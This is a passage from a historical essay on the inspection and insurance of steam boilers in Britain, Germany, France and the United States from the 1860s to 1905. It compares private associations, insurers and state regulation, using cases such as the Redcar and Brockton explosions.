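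Even paying customers often refused to stop work for an internal examination. Hiller's company then had to end the policy or settle for an external examination. Ending the policy lost the customer and left the boiler uninspected. Settling for an external examination kept the premium coming in, but left the company insuring a boiler whose condition it only partly knew.

Charles Thompson, chairman of the same company, explained in 1870 that he had no power to condemn a boiler and could only refuse to renew its insurance. He knew of owners who had kept using defective boilers after his company rejected them, sometimes with disastrous results.

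Dealers could also resell rejected boilers. In Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1900), the official record of a Commons debate, one MP complained that dealers bought boilers that large manufacturers and insurers had turned down. The MP said the boilers rusted in the dealers' yards until small manufacturers bought them, often without an inspection. Refusing insurance protected the insurer from the loss but made the people who worked beside the boiler no safer, and a sale could move the boiler to a workshop with even less money for repairs.

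The government supervised neither the boilers nor the bodies that inspected them. In 1879 a Board of Trade official wrote that the state did not usually regulate how "trading concerns like these associations" carried on their business, and that doing so was not desirable.

### Keeping the government out, 1864–1872

The private inspectors accepted some role for the state. In 1864 Fairbairn suggested to the home secretary, Sir George Grey, that the government should investigate and report on all explosions. He thought the publicity would make owners more careful and make further legislation unnecessary. He also offered the association's services as an official inspector, in return for a yearly grant and a fee for each visit. By then, insurance companies had taken much of the association's business. The Home Office showed some interest at first but let the offer lapse.

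Two years later a boiler explosion brought down a textile mill, and the Home Office sent the civil engineer Robert Rawlinson to investigate. He recommended that private bodies inspect every boiler, that owners keep a certificate for the factory inspector to check, and that stokers be required to hold a certificate of competence. Grey wanted a bill along these lines, but none followed. In this period the Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility.

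In April 1869 three MPs introduced a bill to put the Board of Trade in charge of a national inspection system, with a register of boilers and an inspector-general. Within a week the Manchester association had made a counter-proposal to the home secretary that two independent engineers attend every inquest into a boiler death, so that juries would stop blaming the stoker by default.

Hiller wrote to the president of the Board of Trade in July. He argued that compulsory government inspection would be expensive and inconvenient, and that most leading manufacturers would object to it. He also thought regulations would obstruct improvements in boiler design. He suggested that the government recommend the services of "this and similar institutions" to all boiler owners, and warn them that they would be liable for injuries if they neglected this precaution.

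Board members of Longridge's company travelled to London the same month to lobby MPs. The bill's sponsors withdrew it in August without a debate, probably because of this pressure. They introduced a second bill in March 1870 and withdrew it in July.

By then the House of Commons had appointed a Select Committee on boiler explosions at the request of John Hick, the MP for Bolton. Hick chaired it while also serving on the committee of the Manchester association. Nine of the Select Committee's members sat for Lancashire constituencies, at least eleven came from manufacturing or merchant families, and four were cotton spinners. It heard engineers, boilermakers, inspectors and insurers, but no trade union officials.

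The witnesses largely agreed about why boilers exploded, but they proposed five different schemes for preventing explosions, ranging from compulsory government inspection to voluntary inspection backed by the threat of prosecution or damages. In 1871 the committee rejected every kind of compulsory inspection. It considered explosions too rare to justify compulsory inspection, especially since inspection could not prevent all of them, and it shared Marten's fear that owners would feel less responsible.

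The committee's own evidence suggested that owners had little responsibility to lose, although the argument about responsibility assumed they had a good deal. A boilermaker told the committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". An engineer knew of no case in which a bereaved family had sued a steam user under the Fatal Accidents Act of 1846.

The committee saw this problem, and its main recommendations would have increased the owner's liability. After an explosion, the owner would have to prove that the cause was beyond his control. The committee also wanted to abolish the doctrine of common employment, under which injured workers could not recover damages if a fellow worker had been negligent. And it called for an official investigation of every explosion, even if no one had died.

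These proposals matched the views of the private inspectors and would have brought them more customers. Fressoz points out that boiler insurers stood to gain from making owners legally responsible, because an owner who might have to pay for an accident had more reason to buy a policy. Even so, if courts had made owners pay for the deaths they caused, many more owners might have asked for inspection, although the threat would have meant little to those who couldn't pay damages. The committee had argued against compulsory inspection, but Parliament did not enact the liability rules it proposed instead. The bills of 1871 and 1872 that would have carried out its main recommendations got no further than their first stages.

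### The unions and the Act of 1882

In 1875 the Trades Union Congress voted unanimously for the government to examine and certify the men who ran engines and boilers. The unions thought misuse caused more explosions than bad construction did. They did not reject inspection, but one delegate argued that it could not prevent an individual's negligence. The unions, whose members stood to gain from higher wages, claimed that employers opposed certificates because qualified men would want more pay, and that insurers opposed them because they would sell fewer policies.

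The Manchester association asked the home secretary for new legislation in 1876 and again in 1880. It then drafted a bill, which its president, Hugh Mason, brought into the Commons. Mason owned a cotton mill and had succeeded Fairbairn as president. Two trade union MPs, Thomas Burt and Henry Broadhurst, helped promote the bill.

In his February 1882 speech, recorded in Hansard, Mason described an explosion at Batley that had killed 16 people. The owner had bought the boiler second-hand, used it for 25 years and put a large stone on the safety valve to raise the pressure. The coroner's jury ruled the deaths accidental. MPs protested, the home secretary ordered a scientific inquiry, and a court then convicted the owner of manslaughter and imprisoned him for 12 months. Mason wanted a proper inquiry after every explosion.

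He also said the bill was not meant to enforce inspection. Its promoters hoped to persuade steam users that joining a voluntary association was in their interest. To support this, he told MPs that no employee of a member of his own association had ever died in a boiler explosion. But he was the association's president, and its members may have been unusually careful before they joined.

Joseph Chamberlain, president of the Board of Trade, supported the bill, although he did not think it very strong. He argued that inquiries into railway accidents and shipwrecks had worked well, and that knowing the cause of an accident was halfway to preventing the next one. The MP David Mac Iver objected that nothing in the bill gave owners a reason to have their boilers inspected. Chamberlain did add a clause in March letting the court of inquiry decide who should pay its costs, so that an explosion could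 become expensive for a negligent owner.

The Boiler Explosions Act became law in July 1882. It required owners to report explosions to the Board of Trade, which could send an independent engineer to make a preliminary inquiry. The Board could also order a formal investigation by a court of at least two commissioners, according to the text in the Irish Statute Book. The Act did not require boilers to be inspected or the men who ran them to hold certificates, and MPs voted down an attempt to add the certificate requirement.

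Union leaders accepted it mainly because the Employers' Liability Act of 1880 had made it easier for injured workers to claim compensation from their employers, and an official finding of neglect would support such claims. The inquiry could therefore put some pressure on owners even though it came after the explosion.

By 1900 the Board of Trade had held 1,189 inquiries. Thomas Gray, the official who reviewed the early ones, thought many of the explosions had been bound to happen and only the delay was accidental. Many owners had never tried to find out what condition their boilers were in. An MP who was also a director of a boiler insurer told the Commons that the inquiries had greatly helped to persuade owners to have their boilers inspected. His company gained from these inspections, but he was also well placed to see how the inquiries affected owners.

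Persuasion did not work on some owners. Two firms of boilermakers told an owner at Poulton-le-Fylde that his boiler was worn out and could not be repaired. He used it for another two and a half years, until it exploded in September 1900. The Board's engineer called the conditions little short of criminal, but the owner did not have to pay even the costs of the inquiry (Hansard, 1901). This may have been because the Board had held only a preliminary inquiry, and Chamberlain's clause, according to Hansard, had given the power over costs to the court.

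### Redcar and Sydenham

In June 1895 eleven boilers exploded together at Redcar in Yorkshire, killing 12 men and injuring seven. An insurer had covered them as a group for £500, or about £45 each. Its engineers had examined the boilers and recommended changes.

Charles Fenwick, the MP for Wansbeck, told the Commons in 1900 that the insurer had not pressed its recommendations for fear of losing the owner's business. Competition between boiler insurers was intense, and this owner could easily switch to another. Sir William Houldsworth, the MP for North-west Manchester, knew the company and defended it. He pointed to evidence that its engineers had told the owners "over and over again" that the boilers were unsafe and had tried to get them changed. He was not sure whether the company should have cancelled the policy.

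The two men disagreed about the insurer's motives and about how hard it had tried. But in both accounts, the engineers had found a fault and the owners knew about it, yet the insurance continued and the boilers kept running. Another MP, who generally praised the insurers' inspectors, also thought that competition had weakened safety in isolated cases.

Sir Alfred Hickman, who opposed compulsory inspection, thought insurers had more power than this. He argued that if an owner ignored an insurer's warning and someone died, a jury would probably convict the owner of manslaughter. The conviction after Batley partly supports his argument. But at Redcar the jury in effect treated the explosion as unpreventable. Three weeks earlier, a boiler at Halifax had killed five men after corrosion had worn parts of it as thin as an old sixpence. A jury acquitted its owner, who had not had it examined, of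 manslaughter.

Four days after the Redcar explosion, an MP asked the government to make inspection compulsory. According to Hansard, James Bryce, the president of the Board of Trade, replied by citing the Select Committee of 1871. He thought about one boiler in 2,000 still exploded each year, as in 1871, but admitted he did not know for certain how many boilers there were.

Inspectors could also miss or neglect a danger. In January 1901 *The Times* reported the Board of Trade's findings on an explosion at an electricity works in Sydenham, south London. According to Grace's Guide's *Engine, Boiler and Employers' Liability Insurance Co*, the Board found that an inspector for the insurer Longridge founded in 1878 had contributed to the explosion through neglect. The official inquiry judged the quality of an inspection after the boiler had failed, which customers could rarely do for themselves.

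### From four bills to the Act of 1901

During the 1880s the private inspection bodies helped defeat several union-backed bills for compulsory inspection, insurance or certificates. By 1900 the Manchester association had changed its position, and its members were the main supporters of Houldsworth's bill to make inspection compulsory but leave it to private bodies. The bill would have brought the inspectors a great deal of new business. It would also have dealt with the problem at Redcar. Houldsworth argued that the insurer there would never have signed a certificate that the boilers were safe. If the law had required one, the boilers could not legally have been used.

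Fenwick's rival bill would have required inspectors appointed by the Board of Trade to examine each boiler five times a year, twice cold and three times in use. The original text allowed only trained boilermakers to become inspectors, but Fenwick agreed to drop this restriction after critics said it unfairly favored one trade. He preferred government inspectors because they would have more authority than a company that might lose the customer. Another MP objected more directly to Houldsworth's plan, arguing that inspectors chosen by boiler owners would not be impartial and that slum landlords would soon ask to choose their own inspectors too. He wanted the state at least to certify the companies' inspectors.

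The insurer's director agreed that inspection should reach more boilers, since the worst ones went uninspected under a voluntary system. But he did not want government inspectors in factories. He pointed out that experts had no agreed standard of safety, so an inspector with the power to stop any boiler would be relying on personal judgement. Hickman added that the bill gave owners no right of appeal, and that inspectors would tend to be too cautious.

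The director estimated that Fenwick's bill would cost between £750,000 and £1 million. His estimate counted steam pipes, valves and other vessels, because the bill defined "boiler" widely enough to include them. At his lower price of 30 shillings each, inspecting only the roughly 150,000 boilers that generated steam would have cost £225,000. A supporter of inspection replied that owners were already paying the insurers about 30 shillings a boiler.

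The home secretary, Sir Matthew White Ridley, could not imagine any government inspecting and certifying every boiler in the country. He preferred the approach of the mining laws, in which the state set rules, owners followed them at their own expense, and government inspectors checked that they did. He had drafted a clause for factories on this model, which required a safety valve and gauges, an internal examination by a "competent person" every three months, and a full examination by a "competent engineer" every year. He also promised a new Select Committee on the wider question.

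The Factory and Workshop Act of 1901 kept Ridley's approach but required less. A competent person had to examine each factory boiler thoroughly at least once every 14 months, and a report had to go into the factory's register. The Act did not define competence or require a licence. An insurer's engineer, an association's inspector or any other suitably qualified person could do the examination.

Parliament had made inspection compulsory, as the unions' allies wanted, and left it in private hands, as the Manchester association wanted. Stokers still didn't need a certificate. The factory owner chose and paid the examiner, and could look for another if that one was too strict.

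## Germany and France, 1865–1914: associations that did the state's inspections

Prussian law had required boiler inspection for 45 years when Britain made it compulsory in 1901. From 1872, Prussian owners could choose a state official or an engineer from a recognised owners' association to carry out the required inspection. Baden adopted a similar arrangement in 1874. France abolished yearly state inspections in 1865. From 1880 it required owners to have their boilers examined, but did not specify who should do it.

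### The Mannheim association

On 28 January 1865 a boiler exploded in a brewery in Mannheim, the largest industrial centre in the Grand Duchy of Baden. The explosion killed the attendant and seriously injured four men. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, part of a local history trail, the boiler's shell had cracked and its water had run low. An inspector might have found the crack in time, but Baden had no boiler inspections.

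Twenty-two Baden businessmen founded a society in January 1866 to inspect and insure boilers. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* describes it as a system of voluntary inspection on the English model. Few boiler owners joined until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on all of them to become members. The society could afford a full-time inspector only after that, so even this voluntary scheme needed government encouragement.

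The inspector was Carl Isambert, a 29-year-old engineer from a mining and iron company. On his first tour he found badly designed boilers, wedged safety valves, and owners and staff who did not know how to run their boilers safely or economically. He had far fewer complaints on his second tour. A year later he told the society's general meeting that none of the boilers he had inspected was still in acute danger of exploding. He also reported that some owners had awaited him "like a sick person awaits a doctor".

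An association in Magdeburg, Prussia, reported similar progress. TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine* says that the association's engineer Rudolf Weinlig reduced external damage from 60 to 20 percent between 1871 and 1873, and internal hazards from 30 to 16 percent. These percentages are presumably shares of the boilers he inspected.

Falling fault counts are in one way better evidence than a low number of explosions among members. If the engineers mostly reinspected the same boilers, self-selection cannot explain the improvement, because the owners were the same both times. But Isambert and Weinlig were also judging their own work. Boiler safety had no binding standards until the 1880s, and the associations' engineers decided for themselves what counted as a fault.

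Hamburg's boiler operators and shipping companies founded an association in 1869, and Munich followed in 1870. Within ten years of the Mannheim society's founding, Germany had about twenty such associations.

### Prussia before 1872

Prussia had started with state control. Poerschke's history of German trade inspection, *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland* (1911), begins with a royal order of 1831 on installing and using steam engines, which was really about boilers. Further rules on permits and safe operation followed over the next twenty years, but experience showed that rules alone did not keep a properly installed boiler safe.

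A law of 7 May 1856 introduced regular boiler inspections, which owners had to allow and pay for. A regulation that August gave the work to the royal district building officials. They examined the boilers only externally, and their checks covered the safety devices. According to TÜV Nord, most of them lacked the experience and specialist knowledge for the job.

Poerschke writes that boiler owners in some places formed associations to make up for the lack of internal examinations. The first Prussian associations therefore added to state inspection, and their members presumably paid for both.

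### The exemption of 1872

A law of 3 May 1872 and a regulation of 24 June changed this. The regulation, as printed in the *Amtsblatt der Königlichen Regierung zu Düsseldorf* (1872), first set out what a state inspector had to do.

Every two years the inspector examined the boiler externally, without warning, and checked whether the attendant understood the safety devices. Every six years the inspector examined it internally and carried out a hydrostatic test. The owner got at least four weeks' notice of the internal examination, and the inspector tried to agree on a convenient date. The inspector could have brickwork taken down to reach hidden plates, and the owner had to supply the labour for free.

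The inspector wrote the findings in a book that stayed with the boiler and sent a copy to the local police, who had to see that the owner fixed any defects. If a boiler was in immediate danger of failing, the inspector had to forbid its use until the owner had removed the danger and the boiler had passed a complete new examination. If an owner did not make a boiler available for examination, the police could shut it down at the inspector's request.

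The regulation allowed the trade minister to exempt boilers from all this if their owners belonged to an association that had them inspected regularly and carefully. The government had to announce each exemption and each withdrawal in the official gazette. At the end of each year, the association had to send the district government a list of its members and their boilers, with the type and result of every examination. It also had to tell the state inspector immediately whenever a boiler came under its supervision or left it.

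This last duty dealt with a weakness of the British system, in which an owner whose insurer refused to renew a policy could go on using the boiler without inspection. A Prussian owner who left an association or was expelled came back under inspection by a state official, who could stop the boiler. The association still lost a subscription, so its engineers had some reason to keep members happy.

The gazette printed the regulation on 20 July 1872. On 31 October, textile manufacturers in Elberfeld and Barmen, two towns in the Düsseldorf district, founded an association. Its successor, TÜV Rheinland, says they wanted to reduce accidents. The timing suggests the exemption mattered to them too.

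### Fees and other services

The state inspector charged five thalers for an external examination, or half that for each further boiler at the same works, and ten for an internal one. Over six years, an owner with one boiler paid 20 thalers for two external examinations at five each and a combined one at ten. At about three shillings to the thaler, this was roughly ten shillings a year, a third of the Manchester association's original charge. But the Manchester inspector came five times a year, while the Prussian official came once every two years.

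The local police set and collected the bill for state inspections, so the inspector did not have to ask the owner for money. The regulation did not set a price for the associations' inspections. Members paid their association, which employed the engineers.

Associations also offered services that state officials did not, including help with saving coal. The Magdeburg association hired an experienced stoker in 1874 to train others, but factory owners showed little interest because training cost money and took men away from work. In 1885 a competition showed that trained stokers needed half as much coal as untrained ones to make the same amount of steam. After that, according to TÜV Nord, the courses were suddenly in great demand. The German associations got owners to pay for training by showing them that it saved fuel, whereas British unions had tried and failed to have certificates for stokers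 required by law.

### Baden's version

Baden made boiler inspection compulsory only after boiler owners there had set up an association. Schlusser's *Die bau- und feuerpolizeilichen Vorschriften im Grossherzogthum Baden* (1889) reprints the law of 22 January 1874, which required owners, their managers and the workers who tended boilers to use the prescribed safety devices and to keep dangerous boilers out of operation. Anyone who broke this rule faced a fine of up to 600 marks or up to three months in prison. Owners had to allow official inspections and pay for them.

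A state expert had to inspect a new boiler before it went into use, but under an ordinance that March, an association's expert did so instead if the owner was a member. The association had to give its experts officially certified pressure gauges so that they and the state's experts measured pressure in the same way.

An official directory entry, *Dampfkessel-Ueberwachung*, lists four state experts for the whole grand duchy, all of them district engineers of the state railway. According to the entry, the Mannheim society had state recognition and could inspect boilers "with official effect".

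Baden had no state inspections when the society began. The state introduced them eight years later and accepted the society's inspections in place of its own. Deutschlandmuseum says instead that the society's success led the state to abandon inspections it was already doing.

### Permits, standards and non-members

The associations' role grew in the 1880s. According to TÜV Nord, Weinlig met Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, in 1884 and persuaded him that the associations should also grant operating permits and approve new boilers for use. "Grant" may be too strong, because the imperial trade code left permits to the public authorities. Under Baden's ordinance of 1883, for example, the society's inspector checked a member's application, wrote an opinion and, if it was favourable, drafted the conditions of the permit. The district council then made the decision if the boiler was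 stationary.

The associations also wrote technical standards. The imperial rules of 1871 required a hydrostatic test for every new boiler but did not set how thick the plates had to be. The test pressure was twice the working pressure for boilers working at up to five atmospheres, and five atmospheres above the working pressure for the rest. In 1881 the associations agreed on principles for testing boiler materials, known as the Würzburg standards, and in 1884 on guidelines for calculating plate thickness, known as the Hamburg standards. TÜV Nord says the state in effect recognised both as official rules.

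The last power the associations gained was to inspect boilers whose owners had not joined. TÜV Nord says that imperial trade regulations granted it on 1 April 1900, when 28 associations with 273 engineers were looking after 89,000 boilers.

Germany was a federation, and each state decided how far to delegate boiler inspection to the associations. In 1910 the Duchy of Oldenburg, in the north-west, still assigned inspections to its own trade inspectors, according to a ministerial notice in the *Gesetzblatt für das Herzogtum Oldenburg* (1910). Association engineers could replace them only for members' boilers, and the trade inspectors also had to make sure that every boiler in the duchy was inspected regularly.

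### Were the owners judging themselves?

A critic could describe this as owners inspecting their own boilers with the state's approval, since the owners founded the associations and paid the engineers, and the associations wrote the standards. According to Meile der Innovationen, the German states saved money by handing over more of their inspection duties around 1900, and companies kept the state out of their operations. Ina vom Feld's study of Prussian boiler law from 1831 to 1914, listed among the legal histories in the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *Recht in der Industriellen Revolution*, describes its subject in the title as *Staatsentlastung*, or relief for the state.

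Workers had the most to lose from a boiler explosion but were not members of the associations. Factories kept boilers close to where people worked because drive belts could not be very long and short pipes wasted less steam, so an explosion was likely to hit workers.

The criticism was literally true in one case, because the regulation of 1872 also let the minister exempt a single owner who had made suitable arrangements for inspecting his own boilers. Oldenburg had a similar exception, but by 1910 it required state officials to check such an owner's permit applications and test new boilers before use. Oldenburg could leave both tasks to an association's engineers, so it apparently trusted a single owner less than a group of owners.

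Unlike an engineer on one factory's payroll, an association's engineer answered to many owners, most of whom had nothing to gain from leniency towards one of them. Leniency could also hurt them, because the minister could withdraw the exemption from the whole association. So even a member who wanted a lenient inspection for himself had reason to want strict ones for the others.

The inspection figures also suggest that owners did not join associations to avoid scrutiny. *Die Dampfkesselüberwachung in Baden im Jahrzehnt 1900/1909*, a set of official statistics, records 9,277 external examinations of 4,652 boilers in 1909, or about two per boiler. Inspectors also examined 2,267 boilers internally, nearly half of the total, up from 30 percent in 1900. The Prussian rules of 1872 had required only one external examination every two years and one internal examination every six. Baden's figures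 combine the work of state and association inspectors, so they do not show which were more thorough. But an owner who wanted as few inspections as possible would probably have done better under the Prussian state's minimum.

Frequent visits can still be superficial. In 1900 each association engineer in Germany was responsible for about 326 boilers. At Baden's rate that year of about two examinations per boiler, an engineer would have made about 650 examinations, or roughly two every working day, while also travelling between them.

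The state's supervision of the associations was also weaker than it looked. The associations wrote the yearly reports themselves, and the 1872 regulation did not provide for state officials to re-examine a sample of members' boilers. An association that missed defects would have kept sending in reassuring reports until a boiler exploded.

The minister could then withdraw the exemption, but the more boilers an association inspected, the harder it was to carry out this threat. If Baden had withdrawn its recognition of the Mannheim society, four railway engineers who already had other work would have had to inspect the society's boilers.

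Oldenburg had a more precise penalty. An association chose and paid its engineers, but under the state's earlier notice, in the *Gesetzblatt für das Herzogthum Oldenburg* (1894), they could carry out official examinations only with powers from the ministry. The ministry could revoke those powers, or the whole association's privilege, at any time, so it could remove one careless engineer without finding someone else to inspect all the members' boilers.

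On balance, the charge of self-judgement fits the exemptions for single owners and, to some extent, the writing of standards, but it fits routine inspection less well. Germany also had the lowest explosion rate of the four countries Fressoz compares for 1882–92, which would be surprising if its inspectors had been especially lax. The main weakness was that the state relied on the associations to report their own failures.

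### France after 1865

In January 1865, under pressure from industrialists, the French government abolished both its thickness rule and the mining engineers' yearly visits. The decree kept only two requirements, a second safety valve and a water-level indicator. According to Fressoz, it was meant to give boilermakers more freedom and more responsibility. Under the thickness rule, a maker who used better iron still had to make the plates just as thick. Ending the yearly visits probably did little harm to safety, since the engineers had looked only at the outside of the boiler.

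The industrial society of Mulhouse, in Alsace, had long criticised the state's rules. Fressoz writes that it founded an association of steam-engine owners in 1865, modelled on the one in Manchester. France lost this association when Germany annexed Alsace in 1871, but owners founded 11 more in France between 1870 and 1900.

A French decree of 1880 required every boiler to be examined internally and externally once a year. On paper this was much stricter than the Prussian rule of one internal examination every six years. But the decree did not say who should do the examining, so owners had to find their own examiner, as they did under the British Act of 1901. The state's mining engineers provided only minimal oversight.

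By the early twentieth century, the French associations inspected about 30 percent of the country's 100,000 boilers. The German share was probably about twice as high. TÜV Rheinland gives a German total of 140,000 boilers around 1899, and the associations' 89,000 would be 64 percent of that. The comparison is rough because the two German figures come from different company histories and the 89,000 may include some non-members' boilers.

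The difference in the law may help explain the gap. A German owner who stayed out of an association got a state inspector instead, so he faced inspection whether or not he joined. A French owner who stayed out could choose any examiner, perhaps a cheaper or more lenient one.

Small and scattered boilers were the hardest to reach. Fressoz says that in France locomobiles, the portable steam engines farmers used for threshing, were less safe than factory boilers because they had less supervision and less consistent maintenance. In Baden, though, inspectors must have seen nearly all the locomobiles in 1909. There were 1,517 of them, about a third of all Baden's boilers, and only 35 boilers of any kind went without an external examination that year.

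## The United States, 1866–1919: insurers, the boiler code and state-commissioned inspectors

Congress regulated steamboat boilers from 1838 but left factory boilers to the states, and few states did much to regulate them before the twentieth century. Insurance companies inspected them instead. From 1866 a company in Hartford, Connecticut, sold inspection and insurance together, and its competitors later did the same. In 1905 a boiler that the company had insured and recently inspected exploded in Massachusetts and killed 58 people. States then began to set binding rules for how makers built boilers, and insurers' inspectors did much of the work of applying them.

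### The Hartford company

In 1857 some young men in Hartford formed the Polytechnic Club to discuss practical science. They had a local reason to be interested in boilers, because one had exploded at the city's Fales & Gray works three years earlier, after running for only about a month. According to *Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital*, the investigation mainly blamed the boiler's engineer, who had died in the explosion. Connecticut did not pass a boiler inspection law until ten years after the explosion.

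According to *Insurance in Connecticut* (Woodward, 1897), the club studied the Manchester association and, like some British steam users, wanted the inspector to share the loss if a boiler exploded. The Civil War delayed the plan, and the founders obtained a charter only in June 1866, seven years after the first British boiler insurer opened.

At first almost nobody wanted the policies. The first president tried to resign after a few weeks, and several directors sold their shares. J. M. Allen, a club member who became president in September 1867, often travelled by night and spent his days persuading factory owners to buy policies.

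The company's report for February 1869 appeared in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. Its inspectors examined 332 boilers that month and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and knocked a hole in it. The inspectors also found 22 overloaded safety valves and condemned four boilers as beyond repair.

The report criticized state and city laws for requiring only a hydrostatic test, which does not reveal scale or corrosion. The company had an interest in making this argument because it sold a different kind of inspection, but Marten had also seen badly corroded boilers pass such tests. The company's inspectors did not look inside every boiler either, and made only 84 internal examinations that month.

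By the end of 1896 the company had 225 inspectors and insured about 62,000 boilers, or roughly 276 per inspector. An engineer in the German associations had about 326 in 1900. The company barred its officers and employees from having a financial interest in any boiler or boiler appliance, so an inspector could not profit by recommending a particular valve. However, it also designed boilers for customers and sometimes supervised their construction, so an inspector who found a fault in one of those boilers might have had to criticise a colleague's work.

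### Where the premium went

Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of American boiler insurance in 1916, describes the company's early prices. Owners paid between 1 and 1.5 percent of the sum insured each year, depending on the boiler pressure, with a minimum of $30. In Fitch's example, a factory owner with two boilers working at 80 pounds per square inch insured each boiler for $750 and the machinery and buildings for $2,500. At 1 percent, the premium on the $4,000 total was $40.

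Boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. If that share applied to this policy, the company spent $20 a year on inspection to protect itself against a loss of at most $4,000. Fewer claims would have covered this cost only if inspection prevented 50 total losses a year per 10,000 boilers, and Britain's explosion rate in the 1860s was only about six per 10,000. As with Longridge's policies in Manchester, the owner was mostly paying for the inspection, and the insurer had little money at risk.

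This changed as policies grew. By 1896 the Hartford company paid for deaths and injuries as well as property, up to the sum insured, whereas British policies had long left out liability to the public. By 1916 one policy could cover several hundred thousand dollars. Fitch recommended this formula for the premium:

G = 2M + N(0.10M + 25) + L

G is the premium in dollars, M is the sum insured in thousands of dollars and N is the number of boilers. L adjusts for the district, since inspectors had to travel further in some places. The $25 per boiler covers inspection, commission and office costs, while the terms containing M cover losses. Without L, the premium for the two-boiler factory is $58.80, of which $8.80 is for losses. If the owner insures the same two boilers for $200,000, the premium is $490, of which $440 is for losses. The inspection costs the same in both cases, but the insurer has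 much more reason to do it well under the larger policy.

Fitch warned that any real saving on inspection risked "a large proportional increase in the loss ratio", meaning losses as a share of premiums. If he meant that an insurer would pay out more in extra claims than it saved, the Hartford company's accounts for 1896 give some reason to doubt him. Woodward reports premiums of $910,054 and losses of $87,078. If half the premiums went on inspection, cutting that spending by a fifth would have saved about $91,000, so losses would have had to more than double before the company was worse off that year.

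They might have doubled, particularly if one of the uninspected boilers had caused a disaster. But Fitch gives no figures for an insurer that cut its inspections. He also worked in the trade and was writing for readers who would have liked to hear that their largest expense was worthwhile.

His evidence of what inspection achieved is a table of defects from *The Locomotive*, the Hartford company's magazine. In 1915 its inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 as dangerous:

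| Selected defects, 1915 | Found | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Scale stuck to the plates | 42,673 | 1,557 |
| Internal corrosion | 17,843 | 867 |
| Defective tubes or flues | 15,156 | 6,683 |
| External corrosion | 10,872 | 932 |
| Cracked plates and heads | 3,371 | 535 |
| Overloaded safety valves | 1,489 | 453 |
| No pressure gauge | 40 | 40 |
| All defects, including types not listed | 178,992 | 22,077 |

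The inspectors clearly found the kinds of fault that made boilers explode. The table cannot show how many explosions they prevented, because many dangerous boilers would have run for years without exploding, and the company itself decided which defects were dangerous.

### Did competition thin the inspections?

The Hartford company had no American competitor for seventeen years, until the American Steam Boiler Insurance Company appeared in 1883. Fitch calls the new company's career "brief and somewhat erratic". A New York court dissolved it and appointed a receiver in November 1893, according to Haight's 1895 appeal judgment in *People v. American Steam Boiler Insurance*.

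Customers wanted to know that an insurer could pay claims. Woodward says that short-lived rivals often tried to attract them with a show of wealth, and that the Hartford company responded in 1887 by doubling its capital to $500,000. By the time Fitch wrote, thirteen companies sold boiler insurance, and most of the newcomers already insured businesses against other kinds of liability.

Premium rates fell from the original 1 to 1.5 percent to an average below 1 percent, and in some cases below half a percent. This did not necessarily leave less money for inspectors, because owners were also insuring their boilers for more. In Fitch's early example, each boiler was insured for $2,000, so a 1 percent premium brought in $20. The usual sum later rose to about $5,000 per boiler, so even half a percent brought in $25.

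The Hartford company's inspectors also reported more dangerous defects, up from 15,116 in 1906 to 22,077 in 1915. Hurried inspectors would probably have found fewer, although the company may have been insuring more boilers by 1915.

Smith, in *Boiler and Machinery Insurance* (1942), gives later figures for the shareholder-owned insurers operating in New York. Between 1937 and 1941 they spent 41 percent of their boiler premiums on inspection, a smaller share than in Fitch's time but more than three times the 12 percent they spent on losses. They spent more on inspecting boilers and machinery than on inspections for workers' compensation insurance, even though workers' compensation brought in more than twelve times as much in premiums.

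Competition may have reduced inspection slightly, but there is no sign in these figures that it caused a collapse. But the figures are averages, so they could hide a cheap company that hardly inspected at all. Fitch does not discuss whether any of the thirteen did this.

Insurers may also have found it harder to undercut each other after 1913, when the trade introduced a manual of rates. By 1942 they priced every boiler policy from such a manual. An insurer could still increase its profit by inspecting less, but it no longer had to do so to match a rival's price.

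### A crack that inspectors could not see

On 22 November 1897 Patrick Shields, an inspector for the Hartford company, went to an elevator factory in Rochester, New York, to check the gauges and safety valve on a working boiler. He had been in the boiler room for less than five minutes when the boiler exploded, killing him and the fireman. The boiler was only four years old and was running at its usual pressure.

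American Machinist printed a letter from Allen, the company's president, about the cause. The boiler had a lap seam, in which rivets join the overlapping edges of two plates. A crack had formed in the outer plate, on the side pressed against the inner one. Someone inside the boiler would have seen only the sound inner plate. The crack was also hidden from outside because it had not yet come through the outer plate, and brickwork covered that part of the seam anyway.

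Allen thought such cracks began in the boilermaker's shop. Workers bent each plate into a cylinder by passing it between rollers, but the last five or six inches slipped off the roller and stayed nearly flat. They then hammered this edge down to meet the other plate, usually while the steel was cold, which could start a small crack. A shell with a lap seam is also not perfectly round where the plates overlap, so the plates bend slightly at the seam each time the pressure rises, and this can slowly deepen a small crack.

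The company's magazine had already printed a warning about these cracks twice. The warning advised makers to shape both ends of a plate before rolling it and to use steel that could bend a long way without breaking. In January 1905 the magazine described another boiler that had burst along an old crack about five feet long. *1905 Lap Joint Boiler Explosion* (2010) reprints the passage.

### The Brockton explosion

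Two months later, shortly before eight in the morning on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The blast brought down the part of the building where about 200 people were working. Gas jets, dry timber and naphtha fed a fire that killed many of those trapped in the wreckage. According to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), 58 people died and 117 were injured.

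The boiler had been insured and inspected since it was built in 1891. An inspector had examined it thoroughly in the maker's shop and given it a hydrostatic test at 150 pounds per square inch. The Hartford company's inspector last examined the inside on 28 December 1904, found no defects and pronounced it safe. As far as the records show, nobody used it again until the day before the explosion.

The boiler had torn open along a lap seam that ran lengthwise. Massachusetts law required a plug that would melt if the water fell too far, and investigators found it intact, so low water was not the cause. The insurer concluded that the seam had contained a hidden crack. Such a crack would leak only after it had passed through the plate or reached a rivet hole. The company said it had no proof that the crack existed in December, but that its inspector could not have seen it if it did.

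The Hartford company had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Five boiler experts at the inquest agreed that no known test could find such a crack, but all five were inspectors, two for the state and three for insurers. Shields's death is more convincing evidence, because he was an experienced boilermaker and would hardly have sat down beside a boiler he suspected was about to burst.

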